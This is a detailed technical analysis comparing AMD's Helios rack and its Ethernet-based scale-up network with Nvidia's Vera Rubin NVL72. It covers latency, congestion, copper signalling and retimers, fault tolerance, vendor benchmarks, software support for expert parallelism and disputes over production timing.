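A GPU loses no time to a slow message if it has other work to do until the message arrives. In training, GPUs that hold copies of a model can add up the updates for one layer while they compute those for the next. When parameters are divided among GPUs, software can fetch the next layer's parameters in advance. With expert parallelism, the operator can split a batch in two so that the GPUs compute one half while the tokens of the other half are in transit.

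Tensor parallelism usually offers no such opportunity. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes its exchanges as "exposed", meaning that no computation overlaps with them. With long inputs, the extra latency still has little effect. For eight GPUs processing 8,192 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, an extra 0.5 microseconds in each of 14 rounds adds 7 microseconds, or less than 3%, to an all-reduce that already takes at least 260 microseconds.

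When a model writes an answer for a single user, the full delay adds to the response time. Serving more users at once makes each step longer, but the added delay stays at 60 microseconds per step, so its share of the step time falls. At 50 tokens per second per user, that share is 0.3%.

### Queues and uneven delays

Shilov also warned that Ethernet might be less deterministic than a dedicated network, meaning that the same message could take longer at some times than at others. Such variation comes mainly from queueing, which happens when two frames need the same output port at the same moment and one has to wait.

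Each UALoE link carries 50 GB/s in one direction. If its frames can hold 4,096 bytes, as in SUE, a full frame takes 82 ns to send. A frame that waits for eight other full frames is delayed by about 0.66 microseconds, as long as it would take to pass through an idle Tomahawk 6.

The longest queues form when many GPUs send to one, a pattern known as incast. If 71 GPUs each send 33 KB to the remaining one, the receiver needs 1.3 microseconds to take in all the data even at its full 1.8 TB/s, regardless of the switch design. The last message therefore arrives 1.3 microseconds later than it would on an empty network. The same transfer would take 1.6 microseconds in Nvidia's rack because its links are slower.

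The makers' claims of steady latency do not account for long waits at a busy output port. Grindley said that Tomahawk Ultra takes 250 ns regardless of other traffic, but he described a test in which all the traffic crosses the chip from point to point, so no two frames compete for a port. Marvell's upper limit of 420 ns for the T100 cannot include such a wait either.

A single late message delays the whole collective. In the example with 60 layers, eight GPUs exchange 56 messages per one-shot all-reduce and 6,720 per token. If one message in 10,000 is late, about half of all tokens contain at least one late message. If each late message adds 5 microseconds, the average delay per token is only about 3 microseconds, compared with 60 from the slower switch. Congestion that recurs in every layer would be much more serious than these rare delays.

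AMD addresses concerns about latency through the layout of the rack. It says that every GPU can reach every other through a single switch, "minimizing latency, improving congestion management" and making communication more efficient, but it gives no latency figure. Del Vecchio told All About Circuits that Tomahawk 6 was also designed with the goal of a single hop, to reduce latency and manage congestion better.

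The argument for a single layer of switches is sound. A second layer would add another 600 to 700 ns per switch and create places where traffic between switches could pile up. With one layer, only the sending GPU has to choose a path, and Kalkunte adds that preventing data loss is easier. According to Xu and colleagues, SUE-T, the Open Compute Project's successor to SUE, even treats congestion control as unnecessary in such networks. But a single hop doesn't reduce incast, and it gives AMD no advantage over Nvidia, because Vera Rubin NVL72 has the same layout.

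Lossless flow control makes the sender wait when a buffer is full, which can also delay messages for other GPUs. Xu and colleagues report that credits cause less of this blocking than pause signals. They list NVLink among the networks that have both credits and link retry.

The Helios switches may have neither feature. Grindley said in September 2025 that Tomahawk Ultra was then the only Broadcom chip with these two features. That fits StorageReview's description of UALoE as using pause signals. Kalkunte's slides call Tomahawk 6 compliant with Ultra Ethernet, but that standard makes both features optional. The pause signals are the most specific reason to expect latency to vary more on Helios than on NVLink, although nobody has published a test under load for either rack.

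The lack of link retry would matter less. At the error rate assumed earlier, a fully loaded Helios rack would have about two damaged frames per second. Even if the GPUs had to resend each frame themselves and the whole rack stopped for a millisecond each time, it would lose only 0.2% of its time.

### Waiting for other GPUs

Some uneven timing comes from outside the network. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 collectives while they fine-tuned four language models on groups of four or eight Nvidia A100, H100 or H200 GPUs. Because the GPUs' clocks were not synchronized, the researchers inferred the order of arrival from how long each GPU spent in the same collective. All the GPUs finish at nearly the same moment, so the one that spent the longest must have arrived first.

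The GPUs reached the communication step hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, although they were identical and tensor parallelism gave them equal amounts of work. With eight GPUs, waiting for the slowest could take up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. A different GPU was slowest each time, so a single faulty chip cannot have been the cause. The researchers traced 78% of the waiting to differences in how long matrix multiplications took. They suspect that automatic changes in GPU clock speed contribute to these differences. Fixing the clock speeds reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

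Larger groups of GPUs wait longer because the slowest of 72 is likely to be slower than the slowest of eight. In simulations, Devraj and colleagues found that a 72-GPU rack needs 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as standard models predict to keep communication to at most 12% of each training step. Going from 72 to 144 GPUs increased communication time by as much as doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s reduced it.

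The study did not include AMD's GPUs, so its percentages may not apply to Helios. The mechanism should still apply, because it arises in the GPUs, not the network. If GPUs reach a collective 500 microseconds apart, a switch that adds half a microsecond lengthens the wait by 0.1%. On this evidence, large training jobs, which concerned Shilov most, are among the workloads least affected by the switch's fixed delay. The delay matters more when a model generates text for a few users, because each calculation is much shorter and the GPUs have less time to drift apart.

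## Copper links, retimers and rack assembly

Whichever protocol the GPUs use, their data crosses the rack as electrical signals in copper wire. On 25 July 2026, two days after AMD launched Helios, Shan and colleagues reported that these signals arrive too weak on most of the rack's scale-up links. They wrote that up to 85% of the links need retimers, which adds up to more than 550 retimer chips per rack. Nvidia's rack has none in its backplane, the set of cables at the back of the rack that joins the trays, according to the same report. They also described unreliable backplanes and a slow start to production for Helios.

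These claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 10,368 wire pairs in the backplane | Follows from AMD's published design |
| $68,928 of cables and connectors per rack | SemiAnalysis's own cost model |
| About 85% of links retimed in Meta's racks | Stated without a source |
| Over 550 retimers per rack, unreliable backplanes, slow production | "Supply chain checks" and engineering analysis |

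The reliability claim has the weakest support, because the article names no supplier and gives no failure rate. AMD has also disputed an earlier SemiAnalysis report that the MI455X might be late. It quickly denied the report and said Helios was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. AMD did launch the rack in that period, but production could still have started slowly.

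### Why a 200 Gbit/s signal fades

A 200 Gbit/s lane uses four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. A symbol lasts about 9 picoseconds, and the signal travels roughly 2 mm along the wire in that time. The receiver has to tell the four levels apart even though each symbol partly smears into its neighbours along the way.

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis of Nvidia's rack, explain why signals degrade in copper links. At high frequencies, the current flows mostly near the surface of the copper, which increases resistance, especially if the surface is rough. The insulation absorbs energy from the signal's electric field and turns it into heat. Connectors and other abrupt changes in the path reflect some of the signal back, and neighbouring wires add noise. Resistance and absorption both increase with the data rate.

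The losses also multiply with distance. If one metre of cable lets half the power through, two metres let through a quarter. A SerDes can compensate for some of the loss by boosting the frequencies that fade most, but this also boosts the noise at those frequencies.

A retimer reads the bits while they are still readable and sends them on as a new signal at full strength and with clean timing. This splits one long link into two shorter ones but adds a little latency. In Helios, the retimers sit in the switch trays, so the GPU's signal must still cross the whole backplane before it reaches one. The retimer shortens the signal's path only by the last stretch to the switch chip. Unless the retimer's receiver is much better than the switch's, most of the links would probably fall only slightly short of working reliably without retimers.

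### How many retimers, and at what cost

The two figures for retimers agree. A standard Helios rack has 5,184 scale-up lanes (72 for each of 72 GPUs), and 85% of them is about 4,406. If each retimer handles eight lanes, the rack needs 551 retimers for those lanes.

These figures fit Meta's rack less well, although Shan and colleagues give the 85% share specifically for Meta's deployment. Meta's rack has six 51.2 Tbit/s switches, enough for 1,536 lanes at 200 Gbit/s. Retiming 85% of those lanes would take only about 160 eight-lane chips, so the figure of 550 must describe the standard rack. SemiAnalysis may have reached it by applying Meta's share to the standard rack's larger number of lanes. The share in standard racks could be lower, which is consistent with the words "up to".

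Shan and colleagues write that the retimers add cost and power, without putting a number on either. With 550 chips, every $10 on the price of a retimer adds $5,500 to the rack, and every watt adds about half a kilowatt. Suppose each one draws 10 watts. Together they would need 5.5 kW, compared with about 42 kW for all six switch trays, based on the roughly 7 kW per tray in ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). (The 7 kW may already include them.)

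Setup may be a bigger nuisance. Paths through the rack differ in length and signal loss, so a setting that suits one lane may not suit another. Shan and colleagues expect tuning all these chips to be very tedious whenever engineers bring up a new rack.

More parts can also fail. Helios has 24 fewer switch chips than Nvidia's rack, but 550 retimers more than cancel that advantage.

### Weak circuits or too many protocols

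In their summary, Shan and colleagues say outright that AMD has a weak SerDes design. Later they are less sure, suggesting that the SerDes may be of inferior quality or may perform worse because AMD wanted the same lanes to carry several protocols at different speeds. Designers can tune a circuit more closely when it is built for one speed and one kind of path.

The rack's layout counts against a third possibility, that the signal has too far to travel. AMD put the switch trays in the middle, with nine compute trays above and nine below. Shan and colleagues write that because there are only six switch trays, signals travel a shorter distance than in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which has nine switch trays. But Helios is also twice as wide, which could lengthen the horizontal part of the route, and they give no cable lengths.

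Nvidia's rack carries this much traffic over copper without retimers. Chu and colleagues describe Nvidia's scale-up circuits as a custom design that runs at twice the rate of the previous generation. Nvidia designs the chips at both ends of each link, whereas in Helios AMD makes the chip at one end and Broadcom the chip at the other. A poor match between the two chips could also weaken a link, so AMD's circuits may not be solely to blame.

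Neither of the suggested causes has much to do with Ethernet. In slides on Ethernet for AI clusters, Broadcom (2025) listed "avoids retimers" among the benefits of a network with a single layer of switches, like the one in Helios. Broadcom sells both the switches and the retimers, and evidently didn't expect such a network to need retimers.

Native UALink at the same speed would therefore have the same problem, because it would send nearly identical signals from the same SerDes over the same copper. Turning off interleaving, which UALink allows, would make the problem slightly worse.

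If native UALink ran at 128 Gbit/s per lane instead, the signal would weaken less and many of the retimers might be unnecessary, but the GPU would lose about a third of its bandwidth. AMD needs the retimers because its lanes run at 200 Gbit/s, whatever protocol they carry. If the multi-protocol design weakened the lanes' signal, the ability to run native UALink may be part of the reason Ethernet needs retimers.

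### Ten thousand wire pairs

Each lane needs two pairs of wires, one for sending and one for receiving, so a GPU's 72 lanes use 144 pairs and the 72 GPUs use 10,368. The connectors on the switch trays add up to the same total. Shan and colleagues describe four banks of connectors on each switch tray, and each bank has four connectors of 108 pairs. That makes 1,728 pairs per tray and 10,368 across six trays.

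Inside the switch trays, thin flyover cables carry signals from the backplane connectors to the switch chips. They pass above the circuit board because its copper traces would lose more of the signal. Shan and colleagues count 1,728 of these cables. One tray has exactly that many wire pairs, so the figure must be per tray, not for the whole rack, and must count each pair as one cable.

They put the cables and connectors at $68,928 per rack, or about $957 per GPU:

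| Part | Cost per rack |
|---|---|
| Backplane | $44,352 |
| Flyover cables | $24,576 |
| Total | $68,928 |

The total is less precise than it looks. The flyover cost is exactly $128 for each of the 192 ports around the twelve switch chips, so SemiAnalysis probably multiplied an estimated unit price by the number of ports. SemiAnalysis calls part of the total "compute tray content", but the arithmetic fits the switch trays better. The total excludes the retimers and the switch chips. Shan and colleagues expect the scale-out network of a very large cluster to cost about $8,000 per GPU, so copper remains a cheap way to connect GPUs within a rack.

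ServeTheHome reports that AMD, like its main competitors, is putting off optical links for as long as it can to save money and power. One drawback of using so much copper is that the trays are hard to insert. Pushing a switch tray into the rack takes 690 pounds of force, about the weight of 313 kg, because the tray has to connect to the cables, the cooling system and the power supply at once. A compute tray takes 265 pounds and has 576 wire pairs for the scale-up network, a third as many as a switch tray.

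### Nvidia's cableless trays

Flyover cables protect the signal but slow assembly. Chu and colleagues call cables the major point of failure in assembling the compute trays for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. Workers had to thread delicate cables through a crowded chassis, and a scratch or a damaged end could ruin a link.

For Vera Rubin, Nvidia replaced most of the cables inside the tray with connectors that join the circuit boards directly. It also moved the network adapters to the front of the tray, so the fast network signal travels only a short distance. The long route through the boards now carries a slower PCIe signal, at 64 Gbit/s per lane, which loses less strength along the way. The boards need more expensive materials, but Chu and colleagues judge that quicker assembly and fewer rejects save more than the added cost.

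Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the change cut the assembly of a compute tray from two hours to five minutes. At those rates, assembling 18 trays takes an hour and a half instead of 36 hours. Andrew Bell, who runs hardware engineering at Nvidia, told Fast Company Middle East that the "cableless" tray still has two cables, one for power and one for networking.

AMD had modelled Helios on the older Nvidia racks, and by the time Nvidia announced its new trays, it was too late for AMD to follow. According to Shan and colleagues, each Helios compute tray has up to twelve flyover cables made by Molex, packed in with cooling tubes and power cables. They blame this design for the slow production.

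The cables in the compute trays connect the GPUs to the network adapters for the scale-out network. AMD would need them with any scale-up protocol, so they are not a drawback of UALoE. The flyover cables in the switch trays do belong to the scale-up network, but a native UALink switch with lanes of the same speed would also need either cables or very good circuit boards. Nvidia's compute trays have hardly any cables, but its backplane still consists of copper cable.

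### When a link or a switch fails

AMD's answer to hardware trouble is to spread each GPU's connections widely. AMD says the GPU's 18 stations lead to different switch trays, so that when one path fails, traffic moves to the others without an operator's help and without ending the job. Each GPU has three links to each of the twelve switches, as ServeTheHome explains, which makes it easy to work out what remains after a failure:

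| Failure | Links left per GPU | Bandwidth left, one way | Bandwidth left, two way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| One link | 35 | 1.75 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |
| One of 12 switches | 33 | 1.65 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| One of 6 switch trays | 30 | 1.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

A failed switch affects all 72 GPUs equally, while a failed link directly affects only one. But the other GPUs have to wait for that one in an all-reduce, so a single failed link may slow the whole rack by almost 3%. If one in a thousand of the rack's 2,592 links were out of service, two or three GPUs would be missing a link, and large all-reduces would run only as fast as those GPUs.

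Links that are weak but still working cause errors. ServeTheHome reported that at Hot Chips in August, AMD described UALoE as a reliable protocol that packs frames dynamically and recovers lost ones by replaying them on the link or retransmitting them end to end. Replay on a link needs support from the switch, so the Tomahawk 6 chips in Helios probably support link retry, although Grindley said in 2025 that only Tomahawk Ultra had it. A poor cable would then add delay and reduce bandwidth before it stopped a program.

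AMD Fabric OS runs on the switches and reacts to faults there, while AMD Fabric Manager sets up and monitors the whole scale-up network. Three copies of Fabric Manager run on the scale-up switches and do not depend on the computers that run the customer's jobs. If one copy fails, the other two keep working, but if two fail, the last becomes read-only. Operators should then be able to see the state of the network but not change it.

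Rerouting cannot help when a compute tray fails, because its four GPUs and the data in their memory are lost. AMD limits the damage by letting operators divide the rack into virtual pods (vPods), which are isolated groups of one or more compute trays. The job in the affected vPod still has to restart from its last checkpoint, but the other vPods keep running. A training job that uses all 72 GPUs does not benefit, because the whole rack is then a single vPod.

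All of this is AMD's description of how the rack should behave. The Hot Chips account covers failures of a link, a switch and a whole tray, but includes no measured failure rates or results from customers' racks.

Nvidia makes a similar but more general promise. A text on its Rubin platform, hosted by the technology services company WWT, describes the systems as "continuously available". If each Nvidia GPU uses all 36 of its switch connections at the reduced rate, it would keep 2.92 TB/s after losing one switch chip and 2.67 TB/s after losing a tray of four, assuming the remaining switches can take over the traffic. Both figures are lower than those for Helios, but Nvidia's backplane has the advantage of containing no active chips to tune or replace.

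### Progress by November

On 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly" and were running their latest models on them. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) also reports that she expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter. A day later, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems.

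Su's statement suggests that the backplane has no fault serious enough to stop racks from running. Many racks could still need rework before they pass their tests, and Su had good reason to present the launch well to investors. In Kovar's account, Su mentioned neither the retimers nor the backplane. Working racks would not show that AMD had removed the retimers either, because retimers are there to make weak links work. The share of racks that pass their first test and the error rates on their links would show whether AMD has solved the reliability problem.

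## Benchmarks and early deployments

Several customers had Helios racks running by November 2026, but no independent benchmark of a full rack is known as of early December. All published performance figures come from AMD. In the best of them, the MI455X is up to 30% ahead of Vera Rubin on one large model, though the network probably accounts for little of that lead.

### Published results

MLPerf is an industry benchmark suite in which companies submit results under common rules. The Inference v6.1 round was the first to include Vera Rubin, and AMD used up to 512 of its older MI355X GPUs, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026). For MLPerf Training 6.0, in June, AMD submitted a run on 64 MI325X GPUs, and Oracle submitted one on 512 GPUs in 64 servers. None of the machines AMD and Oracle used has a scale-up switch, so their results have no bearing on UALoE.

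SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, InferenceX, would be more useful for judging latency because it can compare systems at the same speed per user. In July, Shan and colleagues discussed InferenceX results for the MI355X but presented none for the MI455X.

AMD has published three comparisons of its own:

| Model | Settings | GPUs | MI455X result | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MLPerf Offline | Not given | 21,333 tokens/s per GPU | Vera Rubin: about 16,400 (implied) | Measured by AMD |
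| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32K tokens in, 8K out | Full rack | Up to 15% more tokens/s per GPU | Vera Rubin: no figure given | Modelled by AMD |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Range of speeds per user | Not given | 4 to 34 times the throughput | MI355X | AMD's claim |

The DeepSeek-R1 test is the only measured comparison with Vera Rubin. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AMD ran the test in October and compared the result with Nvidia's published MLPerf v6.1 entry. The GPUs were part of a Helios system, according to *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). Neither article gives Nvidia's score, but a 30% lead implies that it was about 16,400 tokens per second per GPU.

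AMD did not submit the result to MLPerf, so it has not gone through its review. The Offline scenario also suits a rack with a slow switch, because all the requests are available from the start and only total throughput counts. The system can therefore work in very large batches, and the fixed delay of each message hardly matters. Peddie warns that the result does not show how quickly one user would get an answer.

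AMD calculated the speeds of both racks for Kimi K2 Thinking. Burke describes double-digit gains at low, medium and high speeds per user. TechFinitive's *AMD lays down gauntlet to Nvidia with release of Instinct MI455X* gives the maximum as 15% and also mentions AMD's claim of 30% more tokens per dollar. The gains at high speeds per user are weak evidence about the switch, because the calculation can only include the latency that AMD assumed.

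The calculation also dates from July, before Nvidia lowered its specifications. At the time, AMD claimed a 6% lead in memory bandwidth, which has since grown to 21%. With Nvidia's current figures, the same calculation would probably favour AMD more.

AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X, the largest gain among the comparisons. XPU.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud* gives a range of 4 to 34 times, with the highest gains at high speeds per user. The new chip's peak computing speed, memory bandwidth and scale-up bandwidth are only about three to four times higher. The throughput ratio becomes much larger near the older machine's maximum speed per user, because at that speed it can serve very few users at once.

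Moving from eight GPUs to a switched rack of 72 probably helps as well, but any gain from that is not evidence of how UALoE compares with NVLink.

### How much of the lead comes from the network

AMD attributes its DeepSeek-R1 result to higher memory and scale-up bandwidth, according to ServerNews. Its advantage is about 20% in each, and about 15% in 8-bit computing speed. The 30% lead on DeepSeek-R1 is larger than any of these, so memory capacity, software or the test settings must also have contributed.

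A rough calculation shows how little the scale-up bandwidth is likely to explain. Suppose that all eight experts for each token are on other GPUs, which is the worst case for the network. At two bytes per number, each token then sends about 115 KB to its experts in every layer that has them, and the same amount comes back. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 such layers, so the traffic per GPU is:

- 2 × 58 × 115 KB = 13.3 MB for each token
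- 13.3 MB × 21,333 tokens per second = 284 GB/s

This is 16% of the 1.8 TB/s that an MI455X can send. Even if the GPUs did no computing during these transfers, reducing the bandwidth to Nvidia's 1.5 TB/s would lengthen the job by only about 3%. The effect could be somewhat larger if traffic is uneven, and users' prompts add traffic too. It could be close to zero if the transfers overlap with computation.

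AMD may not have needed the rack's network for this test. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 GB at four bits each, which would just fit in the 432 GB of one MI455X and would fit comfortably in two. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so Nvidia needs at least two. Neither Peddie nor ServerNews reports how many GPUs shared each copy of the model.

Extra memory can raise throughput even when both systems use the same number of GPUs. A GPU reads the model's parameters from memory once per batch of tokens, so a larger batch produces more tokens for each read. The memory left after loading the model limits the batch size, and AMD's system has much more of it.

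Burke points out that AMD's claim of 15% more 4-bit computing speed is relative to Nvidia's "dense" figure. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. XPU.pub lists about 40 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for the MI455X and 50 for Rubin, which puts AMD 19% behind.

The 4-bit formats also differ. Nvidia's NVFP4 stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, while the open MXFP4 format stores one for every 32. NVFP4 is more accurate but takes up slightly more space. Shan and colleagues found that the MI455X supports both, so a fair test would have to specify the format and measure answer quality as well as speed.

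### Testing the network itself

The most direct test would time the same collective operations on both racks, such as an all-to-all among 8 GPUs and then among all 72, with messages from a few kilobytes to a gigabyte. The smallest messages would show the fixed delay, and the largest would show the usable bandwidth. The results would also check the earlier estimate that Helios becomes faster than Nvidia's rack for messages above about 4.5 MB.

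Testers would need to run all-reduces twice on Nvidia's rack, with and without addition in the switches, to separate the benefit of that feature from the speed of the links. They should also publish the slowest times alongside the typical ones, and repeat the test while other GPUs are sending data to the same destination. This would show whether Ethernet's timing is less predictable.

Even this test's results would partly reflect differences between the GPUs and between the two companies' communication software. Running the same Helios rack with two kinds of switch would remove both differences. Nobody can do this yet because no native UALink switch is available for the rack. If one becomes available, the GPU may have to run its lanes at 128 Gbit/s, in which case the bandwidth results would not be comparable. Small messages would still give a fair comparison of latency.

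A Helios owner could test whether scale-up bandwidth is the main reason for AMD's lead on DeepSeek-R1 by turning off one of the six switch trays. This would reduce each GPU's bandwidth to 3 TB/s, the same as Nvidia's. If the DeepSeek-R1 result then fell by only about 3%, bandwidth could not be the main reason.

The MI450X, which AMD announced on 12 November, has 288 GB of memory, as much as Rubin, but the same computing speed, memory bandwidth and scale-up links as the MI455X. Comparing the two AMD chips in the same type of rack could therefore help to isolate the effect of the MI455X's extra memory. AMD has given no price or delivery date for the MI450X, according to Peddie.

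### Software for wide expert parallelism

A benchmark of the full rack also requires software that can use all of it. The most demanding case for the scale-up network is wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many more GPUs than the eight in a traditional server. Dividing DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts per layer among 64 GPUs instead of eight would reduce the number on each GPU from 32 to four, leaving more memory to serve additional users.

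Shan and colleagues cite an Nvidia result for the GB200 NVL72, in which groups of 16 or 32 GPUs produced up to 2.28 times as many tokens per GPU as groups of four or eight. Missing software could therefore reduce Helios's possible throughput by more than half, while the slower switch might reduce it by a few percent.

In July 2026, they found no working wide expert parallelism for the MI455X in any of the public software they examined:

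| Software | State on the MI455X in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, the standard AI programming library | Basic support, inactive until a later AMD software release |
| AMD's GPU programs for expert layers | Developing quickly, but a central part unfinished |
| MoRI, AMD's communication library | Support only in a newer part that SGLang did not yet use |
| SGLang, a program for serving models | Built automatically, but not tested on the chip |
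| vLLM, another serving program | Four models on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results |
| ATOM, AMD's own serving program | Data transfer over UALink, but no expert parallelism |

One reason for the delay is that the MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X. It processes threads in groups of 32 instead of 64, so AMD's engineers have to rewrite or retune many of their programs. Nvidia had less of this work to do because Rubin's instruction set is very similar to its predecessor's.

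Most of the remaining work was integration. AMD had already run expert parallelism across 16 MI355X GPUs, and Shan and colleagues expected wide expert parallelism to work on Helios once SGLang used the newer part of MoRI. They were more worried about how few people and machines AMD had. Five or six engineers did most of the work on MoRI, and AMD's software teams often had to move between temporary GPU clusters. AMD had hoped to be running daily automated tests on the MI455X by the July launch but postponed them to October.

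Accuracy tests on the older MI355X found two problems that a speed test alone would have missed. An expert-parallel version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a set of school mathematics problems when it handled 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at other loads. An earlier fault had produced fluent but wrong answers and a score of zero.

The evidence since July is indirect, so it remains unclear whether the public software can now spread a model's experts across the rack, a technique called expert parallelism. AMD's October test showed that the company can run DeepSeek-R1 quickly on Helios, which is progress from the basic support of the summer. However, the published accounts do not mention expert parallelism, and a system with this much memory could get a good Offline score without it.

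Large customers may be further ahead because they write much of their own software. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, has described using its AI model Claude to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. Getting software to run is much easier than making it fast, but the public programs clearly don't show everything these customers can do.

### Analysts' judgments of parity

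Burke wrote at Futurum in July that Helios had reached parity with Vera Rubin NVL72 in its specifications, based on computing speed, memory and peak network bandwidth. He also cited the gains AMD had calculated for Kimi K2 Thinking, but doubted that customers would see exactly those gains. He noted that no third party had published production benchmarks for either rack.

He compared the scale-up networks only by their peak figure, which was the same for both racks at the time. He did not consider latency, congestion or in-switch reduction, so his judgment does not establish whether Ethernet reduces Helios's performance.

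In TechRadar, *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) gives AMD the lead in memory for the whole rack, but in computing speed only per GPU. Since both racks have 72 GPUs, a lead in peak speed per GPU should be just as large for the rack. The choice of format may explain the discrepancy, because the 2.9 exaflops AMD lists for Helios is above Nvidia's dense figure for its rack but below its sparse one. Neither memory nor computing speed is a measure of the network.

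XPU.pub likewise expects "comparable performance", based on the vendors' specifications and the two chips' similar design. Shan and colleagues think the standard MI455X will be competitive with Vera Rubin, though they criticize its links and software. These expectations are reasonable, and AMD's October result supports them for bulk processing. No one has yet tested them independently on workloads in which GPUs exchange many small messages.

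### The dispute over delays

Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would make only engineering samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of the year. It did not expect mass production, or the first tokens from racks in regular service, until the second quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD software executive Anush Elangovan denied this and held to the second half of 2026.

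The two statements did not directly contradict each other, because SemiAnalysis also expected some racks in 2026 and Elangovan did not mention a quantity. AMD made a more testable claim on its website, where it forecast "volume deployments" in the second half of the year.

AMD chief executive Lisa Su announced the start of full-scale production at the July launch, according to ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026). Two days later, Shan and colleagues reported a slow start to production and predicted that Vera Rubin would generate tokens at scale before Helios.

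Helios deliveries began in 2026. On 4 November, Hsiao (2026) reported in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* that AMD had told investors about its first revenue-earning Helios shipments. Peddie writes that the server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November.

AMD was therefore right that Helios would arrive in the second half of the year. Su said five large customers were already running their latest models on it, which suggests that SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic about first use, unless those racks were still only for testing. The forecast about mass production is still unresolved. AMD does not publish how many GPUs it sells, and its data-centre revenue includes ordinary server processors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deliveries amount to "volume deployments".

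### Who has the racks and which network they use

It is unclear whether HPE had started shipping Helios racks by early December. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*, dated 2 December, describes HPE as due to ship them and says the global launch is scheduled for 2026. HPE's first Helios order, worth $1.2 billion, came from the cloud company Vultr, but HPE has not said when it will deliver. Some of the article's information may be old, because it gives the rack's memory bandwidth as 1.4 PB/s, which matches AMD's plans from 2025 and not the finished product's 1.67 PB/s.

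| Supplier or customer | Position by early December 2026 | Scale-up network |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Shipping since early November | UALoE, inferred from AMD's design |
| HPE | Order from Vultr, no delivery date | UALoE through HPE's own switch with a Broadcom chip |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle | First racks running, according to AMD | UALoE, inferred from AMD's design |
| Meta | Early systems running or in testing | Ethernet, with smaller switches planned for its own version |

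The inference about Supermicro and the four customers is safe because, without a native UALink switch, every rack delivered so far must use Ethernet.

Large orders are weak evidence that this network performs well, because some buyers have financial reasons to choose AMD. Shan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Meta could receive AMD shares worth close to 105% of their spending if they buy enough computing power and AMD's share price reaches $600. Those terms could make a rack attractive even if its network were noticeably slower than NVLink.

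Microsoft's order may be a better sign. The company skipped AMD's MI325X and MI355X after trouble with the MI300X's memory and software, but has now decided to deploy Helios. However, SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's racks, so the order may not be fully independent of AMD's agreement with OpenAI.
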